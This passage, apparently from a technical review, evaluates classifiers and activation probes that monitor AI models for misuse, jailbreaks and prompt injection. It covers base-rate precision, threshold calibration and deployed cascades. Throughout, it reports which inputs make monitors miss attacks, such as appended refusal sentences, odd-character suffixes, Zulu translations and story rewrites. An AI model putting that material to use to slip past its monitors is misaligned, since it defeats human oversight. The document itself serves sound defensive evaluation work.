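| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

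These percentages include harmful responses that the guard had already missed. WildGuard originally detected 67.4% of the 282, so adding a refusal sentence reversed more than half of its correct detections. On a second dataset, with the sentence at the end of the response, 59.4% of verdicts flipped. More complete refusals had a larger effect. With WildGuard, a fragment that expressed no refusal flipped no verdicts, a plain refusal flipped 21.4%, and a refusal with an apology flipped 37.7%.

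The two Nemotron guards were affected least, with a refusal having little more effect than a control sentence. Both were trained on data derived from Aegis2, whose developers had added 5,200 synthetic safe responses. These responses refuse directly, explain the possible harm, offer other help or change the subject, so a guard trained on them has ways to recognise a safe response other than looking for a refusal. The larger Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard models also did fairly well, although their developers haven't disclosed the training data. The guards differ in many other respects, so the comparison doesn't prove that the added responses made the Nemotron guards more resistant. Training otherwise identical guards with and without those responses would be a better test.

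Feng and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut from seven guards without retraining them. They looked for attention heads (parts of a language model that move information between tokens) and neurons that contribute to the flips. Their method learns an on-off switch for each one, favoring settings where the components left on reproduce the guard's normal verdicts and those switched off reproduce the mistaken ones. They then permanently disabled the switched-off components, which made up 0.7% to 8.6% of the total, depending on the guard.

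Across the seven guards, the average share of flipped verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, slightly below the 4.2% that control sentences had caused before the change. WildGuard's rate fell from 37.7% to 2.9%, but GuardReasoner 1B's was still 11.7%. The method used only examples with the refusal at the start, but it also reduced flips when the refusal came in the middle or at the end. The guards still recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before.

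Part of the improvement may have come from the guards flagging more responses overall. Average recall on unaltered responses rose from 71.6% to 76.7% while F1 stayed almost the same, so precision must have dropped. For Llama Guard 3 1B, the reported scores imply that precision fell from about 70% to 56%. The main tests after masking used the same three refusal sentences that were used to find the components, so they don't show how well masking works with other wording.

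### Whether the fault lies in the data or the activations

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning surface patterns is inherent to probing, because three types of classifier and probes on three layers all failed in similar ways. But all of these probes were trained on data in which harmful and benign prompts also differ in topic and phrasing. A rule based on phrasing makes almost no errors on such data, so training doesn't favour a rule based on harm. The training data needs to include harmless prompts phrased like harmful ones for the classifier to learn that phrasing doesn't matter.

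The same team's results give some reason to blame the data or the probe instead of the language model. When the team asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, they answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. The models could therefore work out the answer, but it may not have been present in the activations the probe read, because the model does further processing after it receives the question. The team also reports these results only for the original prompts, not for those with the harmful words replaced.

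Where a probe reads the activations may also matter. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds a short instruction to classify the prompt after the user's message, then trains the probe on the activations at the end of that instruction. This consistently improved detection on datasets held out of training. The ranking improved even when the instruction used placeholder names for the classes. Naming them "malicious" and "benign" helped at low false-positive rates.

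An edit shows what one trained classifier relies on. Retraining on better data may change that, as it did for the code-authorship classifiers once the unused template code was removed. To test whether activations can support a better probe, researchers need to retrain the same classifier and change only the training data.

### Training on matched pairs

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) ran this experiment on six open models using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent works with simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. A probe should flag the moment just after the agent reads a file, email or other item containing an injection.

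The negatives in the usual training data come from other moments in the same attacked runs, so attacks differ from them in position and length as well as in content. A simple classifier that used only seven numbers about position and length reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test, compared with 0.97 to 1.00 for the standard probes.

Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of matched negative. A clean twin is the same moment in a run of the same task without an attack. A look-alike has the formatting of the injection but contains a harmless notice, such as news that a meeting has moved. They also added attacks without the formatting, so that formatting alone would not predict the label in either direction.

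The next table compares the same type of classifier trained on each of the two datasets. "Familiar" applications appeared in training with different tasks, and "new" ones did not appear at all. The AUC measures how well the classifier separates attacks from their clean twins. The other columns show the share of cases flagged at a threshold of 0.5. All figures are medians over the six models.

| Applications | Training data | AUC | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Unformatted attacks |
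|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Usual | 0.92 | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| Familiar | With matched cases | 0.98 | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
| New | Usual | 0.91 | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% |
| New | With matched cases | 0.92 | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |

In familiar applications, the better data removed most false alarms with almost no loss of detection. The harmless instructions, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, are especially good evidence because neither probe was trained on any. The activations contained enough information for a better probe, but training on the usual data hadn't led the classifier to use it. These results call for some caution because AgentDojo reuses the attacker's account details within an application, and a probe could learn to recognise them.

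The improvement is less convincing in new applications. The AUC barely changed, and the probe missed many more unformatted attacks. Much of the reduction in false alarms there probably came from the probe scoring everything lower, and raising the threshold could have had the same effect.

Kale and Vishwanath also added the new cases to training one kind at a time. In familiar applications, adding clean twins cut false alarms on other clean twins from 57% to 22%. Adding the same number of clean moments from other positions cut them only to 45%, so the matching helped beyond the extra benign data. A probe trained with twins alone still flagged 89% of look-alikes, so it needed both twins and look-alikes in training to avoid false alarms on both.

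A text filter that only counted words and word pairs also improved, with its false alarms on look-alikes in familiar applications falling from 81% to 4%. Since this filter does not use activations, its improvement is further evidence that the problem came from the usual training data.

Other developers have also trained on hard benign prompts, but their published results don't always separate the effect of those prompts from other factors. *CAPTURE* (2025) trains injection detectors on harmless prompts that contain trigger words from NotInject. Its benign test prompts use the same list of words, so a low false-positive rate on them might not hold for other words. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) applies a similar idea to a model's own refusals. It uses another model to write harmless requests that keep sensitive terms such as "SQL injection", because removing those terms would make the sentences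 incoherent.

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes the largest set of pairs. For every narrow category of harmful request, its developers wrote specifications for harmless prompts on the same topic and with much of the same vocabulary. For example, a pair might contain a request for help with arson and a question about investigating fires. The developers also applied the same role-play frames and encodings to both sides. On seven benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model had an average false-positive rate of 4.3% and missed 9.5% of harmful prompts. The pairs, the size of the dataset and many other choices all affected those scores.

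Matched pairs remove only the shortcuts their designers thought to match. Kale and Vishwanath's look-alikes all used one formatting style. When the team put harmless notices into two other styles, the improved probe still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications, down from 92%. An early version of HaloGuard's data included translations of harmful prompts only, and the resulting guard flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Its developers fixed this by translating the harmless prompts too.

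Pairs also make leakage easier. If a harmful prompt is in the training set and its harmless partner is in the test set, the classifier has already seen most of the test prompt with the opposite label. HaloGuard's developers therefore keep both prompts, along with every translation and disguised version, in the same set.

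## False alarms, thresholds and the rarity of misuse

Better training data can prevent many false alarms, as it did in the experiment with matched pairs, but it can't change how rare misuse is. If one conversation in 100,000 is misuse, a classifier that wrongly flags one benign conversation in 1,000 will raise about a hundred false alarms for every true one.

### Precision at a realistic base rate

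Suppose a classifier screens N conversations and a share π of them are misuse. With recall R and false-positive rate F, it raises RπN true flags and F(1 − π)N false ones. Dividing the true flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π))

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, to software that searches a computer network's logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions that each affect ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. A detector that catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000 then has a precision of about 66%. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, precision is about 2%. Recall matters much less, since lowering it from 100% to 70% at the lower false-positive rate only reduces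 precision from 66% to 58%. Several detectors whose published results Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high.

Suppose a company screens 10 million AI conversations, 100 of which are misuse, with a classifier that has 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The classifier flags 90 misuse conversations and about 10,000 benign ones, so its precision is 0.9%. On a benchmark that is 47% malicious, like Fomin's collection, the same classifier would have a precision of 99.9%.

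Catching all 100 misuse cases would raise precision only to 1%. For half the flags to be correct at 90% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 9 in a million. If a classifier raises no false alarms on n benign examples, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is roughly 3/n, so a developer would need more than 300,000 benign examples without a false alarm to demonstrate a rate that low.

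Published tests are usually much smaller than real traffic, with a far higher share of attacks than real traffic probably has. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations of detectors that look for signs that injected instructions have taken over an AI agent. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

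The same team calculated how several detectors would perform if 2% of an agent's sessions were attacks. One with an AUC of 0.879 would have a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. Another, with an AUC of 0.936, would have a precision of 23.8%. A third raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions, but its false-positive rate could still be 0.4%, which would mean 40,000 false flags in the hypothetical example.

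Overlooking the base rate can make a detector seem ready for use when it isn't. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) presents a detector for attacks spread over several messages and cites the detector's 81.5% precision as evidence that its attack patterns are specific enough for production use. Attacks made up 5.5% of the test conversations. At the same recall (90.8%) and false-positive rate (1.2%), precision would be about 7% if one conversation in 1,000 were an attack, and less than 0.1% if one in 100,000 were.

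### Adding a second check

The company in the example could send every flagged conversation to a second classifier with 95% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%.

| | Misuse | Benign | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| Flagged by the first classifier | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Also flagged by the second | 85.5 | about 100 | 46% |

The second classifier has to read only about one conversation in 1,000, so the company can afford a slower and more accurate one. The improvement is easiest to follow in odds. Each check multiplies the odds that a flagged conversation is misuse by its recall divided by its false-positive rate, which is 900 for the first classifier and 95 for the second:

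(1/99,999) × 900 × 95 ≈ 0.855

Odds of 0.855 to 1 are a probability of 46%.

Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the classifiers make independent errors. The second classifier wrongly flags 1% of typical benign conversations, but the 10,000 benign conversations it receives aren't typical, because something about them led the first classifier to flag them. If both have learned to treat role-play as a sign of a jailbreak, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes. If it flagged 30% of the 10,000, 3,000 false flags would remain and precision would be 2.8%.

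Some evidence suggests that detectors make similar mistakes. Many of the false alarms in *Peak + Accumulation* came from innocent role-play and creative writing. PIGuard flagged nearly all such harmless requests in the BELLS-O test, so it would be a poor second check on those alarms. Three of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained flagged difficult harmless sessions more often than ordinary ones, at rates of 38.7% and 11.8% for one of them.

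Classifiers built on the same language model may be especially likely to share errors. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes its classifiers as prompted or fine-tuned versions of Claude, several of which can run at once. The report gives no error rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the classifiers' mistakes overlap. A developer can measure the overlap by testing one classifier on benign conversations that another has flagged.

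If both classifiers detect the same misuse cases easily, the second will confirm more than 95% of the first one's true flags. It still can't recover the ten misuse cases that the first classifier missed, because it never receives them.

### How common misuse is

The conclusion depends heavily on the base rate. If one conversation in 1,000 were misuse instead of one in 100,000, the first classifier alone would have a precision of 47%. No one seems to have published an estimate of the share of chatbot conversations that are misuse, although companies have released some related figures.

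The closest figures to a base rate for misuse are estimates of how many people show signs of distress, which isn't misuse but is also rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For suicidal thoughts or plans, the figures are 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, though the message figure uses a somewhat broader definition. A base rate therefore has little meaning unless it specifies whether it counts messages, conversations or users. OpenAI warns that its estimates could change materially as its methods improve.

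Harmless conversations that resemble misuse also lower a classifier's precision. OpenAI estimated in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as they use it to carry them out. Suppose a scam classifier catches 90% of scammers and wrongly flags 40% of people asking whether a message is a scam. With three such people for every scammer, its precision can't exceed 43%, even if it never flags anyone else. Abbasi and colleagues found a similar effect with hijacked agents. At the same 2% attack rate, one detector's precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were difficult.

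Enforcement figures are a poor measure of the base rate of misuse. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and almost eight times as many in the following six months. More misuse could explain the increase, but so could more users, better detection or stricter enforcement of other rules.

Using a classifier to estimate the base rate is difficult because its false alarms can outnumber the cases it is supposed to count. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) discusses this problem for language models that label content. The share of cases flagged, m, includes both true and false flags:

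m = Rπ + F(1 − π)

In the hypothetical example, m is about 0.1%, roughly 100 times the true share of misuse. Solving for π gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

π = (m − F) / (R − F)

This correction works only if the false-positive rate, F, is known very precisely. If the company believed F was 0.09% when it was actually 0.1%, the corrected estimate would be about 12 misuse cases per 100,000 conversations when the true number is one. If it believed F was 0.11%, the estimate would be negative.

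### Thresholds that do not carry over

The calculations so far assume that the false-positive rate in use is the one the developer intended. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues tested this assumption for four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal state:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. It flags prompts whose pattern of nearest neighbours is unusual for a benign prompt.
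- GradSafe uses gradients, which indicate how the model's weights would change if it were trained on the prompt, and compares them with gradients from known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- A linear probe is trained on MTK's reference prompts.

The detectors were tested on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and twelve families of published jailbreaks. Each threshold was set to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied to benign prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users. MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. The linear probe flagged 12.4% to 19.8%, GradSafe 7.8% to 30.4%, and HiddenDetect 2.6% to 9.8%.

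With only 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could have raised the rate to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. MTK flagged fewer real-user prompts when the team calibrated it on equally small samples of ToxicChat than it did with the Dolly threshold, so the source of the prompts mattered as well as their number.

Using Dolly creates another problem for MTK and the linear probe, because 300 of their 800 benign reference prompts also came from Dolly, although the calibration prompts themselves were new. Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts on these detectors, which made the threshold too low. Fomin's probe likewise raised far fewer false alarms on Enron emails when it had been trained on other Enron emails.

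Calibrating on ToxicChat instead brought MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average recall on Llama-2 fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. The earlier recall had depended partly on a threshold that also flagged almost a quarter of real users' benign prompts.

Phishing detectors have the same problem. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) studied organisations that must calibrate on public collections because they can't easily collect labelled examples of their own legitimate email, for instance because of health-privacy rules. The researchers set thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on older email, then tested the detectors on a 2025 collection. With legitimate email from the SpamAssassin collection, two standard classifiers had false-positive rates about twenty times the 1% target. The table shows how often each detector flagged legitimate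 email in the 2025 collection.

| Legitimate email used for calibration | Word-frequency classifier | Embedding classifier | CyberCane |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin, 2002 | 22.9% | 20.2% | 5.4% |
| CEAS, 2008 | 8.8% | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Ling-Spam, an academic mailing list | 71.7% | 93.6% | 26.9% |

The embedding classifier wrongly flagged 8.9% of the legitimate 2025 emails, even with a threshold above the score of every legitimate SpamAssassin email in the validation set. The standard classifiers still ranked the 2025 emails well and could separate phishing from legitimate mail with thresholds chosen on those emails. The change in legitimate email caused the high false-positive rate. When Hakim and colleagues kept the legitimate email similar and tested on phishing rewritten by language models, false-positive rates stayed close to the budget.

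CyberCane, the team's own detector, scores an email mainly by its similarity to known phishing. It uses legitimate email only to set its threshold, which may be why the threshold carries over better. It still exceeded the false-alarm budget with all three calibration sources, and it caught less phishing than the standard classifiers (86.4% compared with more than 98% in the SpamAssassin test). In that test, a general language model used as a judge stayed within the budget, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, but caught only 56.4% of phishing.

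Axelsson suspected something similar in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency. The intrusion detectors missed many new attacks but didn't raise more false alarms. Axelsson suggested this was because the testers had changed the attacks but not the harmless traffic.

A threshold can also produce fewer false alarms in ordinary use than on the data used to set it. Alfano and colleagues set their 5% threshold on benign conversations that they describe as challenging, so their probe may flag a smaller share of ordinary traffic.

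A company that runs its own chatbot can easily control the false-positive rate without labels. If misuse is very rare, nearly all traffic is benign, so a threshold that flags 0.1% of recent conversations has a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. This method doesn't measure recall, and the company has to reset the threshold as its traffic changes.

### High AUC with low recall

A detector can rank attacks well overall and still miss most of them when its threshold is set to limit false alarms. The next table gives MTK's results in the study by Tehabsim and colleagues, averaged over the twelve jailbreak families, with thresholds set on real users' prompts.

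| Model | AUC | Recall, 5% budget | Recall, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% |

The linear probe on Llama-3 had the highest average recall of any internal detector at a 1% budget, at 41.6%. MTK caught fewer than half as many attacks on the same model, but a developer choosing between them by AUC would have picked MTK, because the probe's AUC was lower, at 0.938.

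Suppose all the jailbreaks in a family score higher than 94% of benign prompts but lower than the other 6%. The AUC is 0.94, but a threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts catches none of the jailbreaks, while one that flags 7% catches all of them. MTK's results on Llama-2 were close to this for SAA, a family that adds strings of odd characters to a request. The AUC for SAA was 0.942, and recall rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

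The characters themselves seem to make MTK miss these requests. On the team's replacement set of 850 different requests, removing the characters raised MTK's recall from 11.2% to 93.5% on Llama-2 and from 0.7% to 96.9% on Llama-3.

At a 5% budget, 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model caught less than 20% of at least one family, despite an AUC of at least 0.85 for that family. Nine still did so when SAA was excluded, and for eight of those nine, the poorly caught families included requests translated into Zulu. Several internal detectors may therefore miss the same attacks.

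The team also tested a filter based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. At a 1% false-alarm budget, the filter caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, but its average recall over all twelve attack families was only 8.5% to 17.1%. Running it alongside another detector and acting if either one fires would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

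### Changing the reference prompts

Recall on a family of jailbreaks can also depend on which examples a detector uses for comparison. When Tehabsim and colleagues randomly redrew only MTK's reference prompts, its recall on SAA with Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%, although its average AUC was fairly stable. To learn which examples matter, they then replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with new ones in the style of SAA. The table shows recall at a 5% budget, averaged over three sets of reference prompts.

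| Model | SAA, before | SAA, after | Other families, before | Other families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100.0% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

As a control, they replaced the same 200 prompts with ordinary malicious ones. Recall on SAA hardly changed on Llama-3 or Vicuna, so the SAA-style examples must have caused the improvement there. On Llama-2, the control lowered recall on the other families to 55.5%, so the small loss in the table isn't necessarily due to the new examples. On Mistral, the control lowered it only to 41.7%, while the SAA-style examples lowered it to 9.5%. Adding examples of a known attack can therefore make a detector much worse at catching other attacks, and an average over all attacks could hide the change.

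The team also found three formatting artefacts among the malicious reference prompts for Llama-2. SAA prompts often resembled these artefacts, and across 50 sets of reference prompts, the AUC on SAA tended to be higher when the set contained more of them (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing the artefacts lowered the AUC, while replacing ordinary malicious prompts had much less effect. The artefacts therefore explain part of the detector's apparent ability to rank SAA prompts, but they had little to do with its low recall at the 5% budget.

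MTK's developers released it with one random seed for each model. The seed determines the reference prompts, the sample of attacks and a random part of the scoring method. The run with the released seed ranked first by average AUC on three models and second on Llama-2, out of about 50 runs with different seeds for each model. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why the developers chose these seeds. They recommend reporting results for several sets of reference prompts, since a single run may be far from typical.

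These experiments used fairly old, small models, and two of the detectors were adapted for some or all of them. Recall here means the share of attack prompts caught, not the share of harmful answers prevented, because the team found its automatic harm labels unreliable.

### What a flag leads to

A precision of 0.9% doesn't make a classifier useless. Let p be its precision, B the benefit of acting on a true flag and H the harm of acting on a false one. Acting on every flag is worthwhile if

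pB > (1 − p)H

At 0.9% precision, H must be less than about 1/111 of B. A flag that only triggers a second automatic check, as in a cascade, easily meets that condition.

Milder actions that affect the user also have drawbacks. Anthropic faced a backlash for rejecting requests or passing them to a weaker model without telling the user, and it then agreed to tell users when this happens (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026).

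A ban needs much higher precision. Even after the second check in the hypothetical example, banning every flagged user would affect about 100 innocent people and 85 or 86 who had misused the system. A human reviewer could read all of these users' flagged conversations, but reading the 10,000 flagged by the first classifier would be much harder. To reach 99% precision while confirming 90% of the true cases, the reviewer would have to wrongly confirm fewer than one of the 100 innocent users on average. Reviewers may also become less careful when most alarms are false. Axelsson cited studies of industrial plants which suggest that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false, but he knew of no such experiments in computer security.

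OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes such a process for possible violence. Trained staff assess flagged accounts and conversations in context before deciding whether a ban is justified, and users can appeal. OpenAI informs the police only if it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). Readers can't tell from the total alone how many referrals were justified.

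Another option is to wait for more evidence before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies for computer networks, where responding to every alarm is expensive. An AI company could wait until an account has several flags. If false alarms were independent and occurred in 0.1% of benign conversations, fewer than 0.5% of innocent users with 100 conversations each would get two or more. But a chemistry teacher whose ordinary questions resemble misuse could be flagged repeatedly, and each new flag would add little evidence of bad intent.

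## What developers report about classifiers built for deployment

Unlike most outside researchers, AI companies have records of how people use their models and control the models themselves. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Reflection AI have published accounts of classifiers for their own systems, in varying detail.

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect cyber misuse in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes do not examine the model's replies. Google drew on this work for the probes it now runs on public versions of Gemini, but the published error rates are for the experimental probes.

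Anthropic trained its original Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic text. Its researchers wrote a "constitution" of rules about permitted and forbidden content, and language models generated examples of both. In later work on classifiers that need less compute, Anthropic found that a linear probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Constitutional Classifiers++ uses a two-stage cascade. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both run cascades that begin with a probe.

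OpenAI published its own probe design in November 2026, in *Training activation classifiers for safety and alignment*, by Makelov, Xu and colleagues. According to Alfano and colleagues, this probe passes each token's activations through a small neural network, combines the tokens with an attention-weighted average, and is trained on one label per conversation turn.

Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI use their Iris Cyber Probe to monitor the company's model Beam. The probe has a small memory that it updates at every token, so its score can depend on earlier parts of the conversation. They also tested an attention probe similar to OpenAI's, which did worse. However, they trained it on different labels than OpenAI used, so the result doesn't measure the performance of OpenAI's own probe.

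### How developers split their data

Kramár and colleagues took benign training prompts from one Google product and benign validation and test prompts from another. None of the benign validation prompts involved coding, but all of the short benign test prompts did. The team therefore chose its thresholds without seeing the kind of traffic on which it would measure false alarms, which made the test harder than a random split.

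The team also found and removed a leak in its long test prompts, which it had made by inserting short harmful requests into large collections of code. Of 2,147 such prompts, 1,711 (about four in five) contained a request that matched one in the probe's training data. Removing them left 436. The paper's list of dataset sizes still includes all 2,147, but the main probes' error rates on long attacks are all multiples of 1/231, so they probably come from the cleaned set.

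The Iris data contains 52,387 conversations for training, 6,390 for validation and 6,282 for testing. Just over half come from deployment, and the rest come from a synthetic campaign and two vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. Alfano and colleagues kept related conversations in the same split, which prevents the template leakage described earlier. The test conversations form 3,619 groups, and they calculated margins of error by resampling whole groups, so that near-copies don't make the results look more certain than they are.

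But every source appears in both training and testing, so the headline results don't measure performance on new sources. The same was true of the results for Fomin's probes before he held out whole datasets. The next table shows the Iris results by source, at thresholds set to flag 1% or 5% of benign validation conversations.

| Source | Harmful detected, 1% setting | Benign flagged, 1% setting | Harmful detected, 5% setting | Benign flagged, 5% setting |
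|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic campaign | 92.1% | 0.2% | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Deployment | 72.7% | 1.3% | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan | 77.0% | 1.8% | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake | 93.2% | 3.6% | 98.1% | 9.6% |

The probe did worse on deployment conversations than on synthetic ones by both measures. At the stricter setting, it missed 27% of harmful deployment conversations and 8% of harmful synthetic ones. The Gray Swan false-positive rates are very uncertain because that source has few benign conversations.

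Alfano and colleagues also trained a probe on synthetic conversations alone, which is close to testing on a held-out dataset. They measured performance with a version of AUC that counts only false-positive rates up to 10%, rescaled so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe scored 0.937 on new synthetic conversations and 0.698 on conversations from deployment and the vendors. A probe trained on a similar amount of data from all the sources scored 0.930 on the synthetic conversations and 0.836 on the others.

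Changes within the synthetic campaign had much less effect. For example, a probe trained on conversations with simulated software tools did almost as well when the tools were real. A developer who tested only such changes could easily have concluded that the probe would work on conversations with real users.

Neither team describes splitting its training and test data by date, so their results don't show how quickly the probes become outdated as people find new uses for AI agents and new ways to attack computers.

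### Short training prompts and long test prompts

Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, but training probes on long prompts is expensive. In one of Kramár and colleagues' experiments, it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. So they trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on long attacks and on benign prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

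Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 100 belong to a harmful request. A probe gives each harmful token a score of 10 and every other token −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt. A standard attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem important, but enough ordinary tokens can still outweigh the harmful ones.

The probe that the team selected for further tests instead calculates a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest:

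score = max over t of (αₜ₋₉vₜ₋₉ + … + αₜvₜ) / (αₜ₋₉ + … + αₜ)

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its weight. In the example, any run of ten tokens inside the harmful request averages 10, however long the rest of the prompt is.

The next table compares this probe with a standard attention probe, a linear probe that averages over all tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash used as an LLM judge.

| Test prompts | Selected probe | Attention probe | Linear probe | LLM judge |
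|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign prompts flagged** | | | | |
| Ordinary coding, short | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.05% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary coding, long | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Security questions, short | 6.7% | 10.1% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations | 11.5% | 3.3% | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | | |
| Short | 8.6% | 10.0% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Long | 3.0% | 87.9% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
| Over several turns | 26.3% | 35.9% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
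| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 43.4% | 47.6% | 20.6% |

The attention probe performed well on short attacks but missed almost nine in ten long ones. A test on short prompts alone would not have revealed this failure. Keeping only the highest score can cause false alarms, because a long prompt contains more harmless text that could trigger the probe. One design that kept the highest-scoring token for each of 20 sets of weights missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long benign prompts.

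Among attacks spread over several turns, the selected probe missed twice as many as the LLM judge. The training set may explain part of this gap, since only 41 of its 3,175 examples were attacks of this kind.

The benign security questions, such as requests to explain past breaches or check code for weaknesses, are a good test of whether a probe reacts to the topic instead of the harm. All four classifiers flagged them far more often than ordinary coding prompts. The rates for security conversations aren't very precise, though. They are multiples of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61 conversations, so one more false alarm would raise the rate by 1.6 points.

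### Choices that used test results

Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and chose among them by their validation results, which keeps the test set out of that choice. They also set their thresholds on validation data, giving false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks because real attacks are rare.

The developers made some other decisions after seeing results that should ideally have stayed hidden. They first gave missed attacks a smaller weight, then raised it because the probes were missing too many. They selected their probe partly because it had beaten simpler designs on the test data. For the cascade of a probe and an LLM judge, they plotted test results for a range of thresholds and picked the best points, which they argue is unlikely to matter much because they varied only one setting.

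They also searched about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. They computed the score partly on some long prompts that they reserved for testing in the main experiments. The designs it found also worked well on another model and other datasets, which is some evidence that they weren't just fitted to the test prompts.

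Arp and colleagues would call these choices biased parameter selection or data snooping. The choices could have inflated small differences between the best probes, but they can't account for a gap as large as the one between missing 3% of long attacks and missing 88%. Kramár and colleagues also disclose all of these choices, which was unusual among the papers in either audit.

### Labels that come from a language model

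Reflection AI's training set has 1,041,072 labelled chunks, each a single request, action or explanation within a conversation. A language model marked the start and end of each chunk, then answered a fixed series of questions about the company's cyber policy. When an answer was uncertain, the model could follow both branches. A chunk received a label only if every branch it followed led to the same verdict.

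Alfano and colleagues excluded unlabeled chunks from both training and evaluation. Arp and colleagues warn against removing uncertain cases from a test set, because classifiers are likely to make more mistakes on them. Removing them can make recall look too high and the false-positive rate too low.

The effect is probably tiny here, because only 99 of about 117,000 test chunks had no label. At the 5% setting, the probe detected 93.1% of 25,004 harmful chunks. If all 99 had been harmful and the probe had missed them all, its recall would have been 92.7%. If all 99 had been benign and the probe had flagged them all, the share of benign chunks flagged would have risen from 10.8% to 10.9%.

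The small number of missing labels may only mean that the language model usually assigned a label, even to difficult chunks. The greater risk comes from using the same procedure to label both the training and test data. If that procedure mislabels some kind of defensive work as an attack, the probe can learn the mistake and the test will count it as correct.

Kimi K3, a general model used as an LLM judge, detected 72.7% of the harmful chunks with the same policy but only one call per chunk. Unlike Kimi K3, the probe had learned from a million decisions by the labelling procedure, so part of its lead may come from matching that procedure's tendencies. Alfano and colleagues note that a probe can beat a single call to a language model without surpassing the procedure that labelled its training data.

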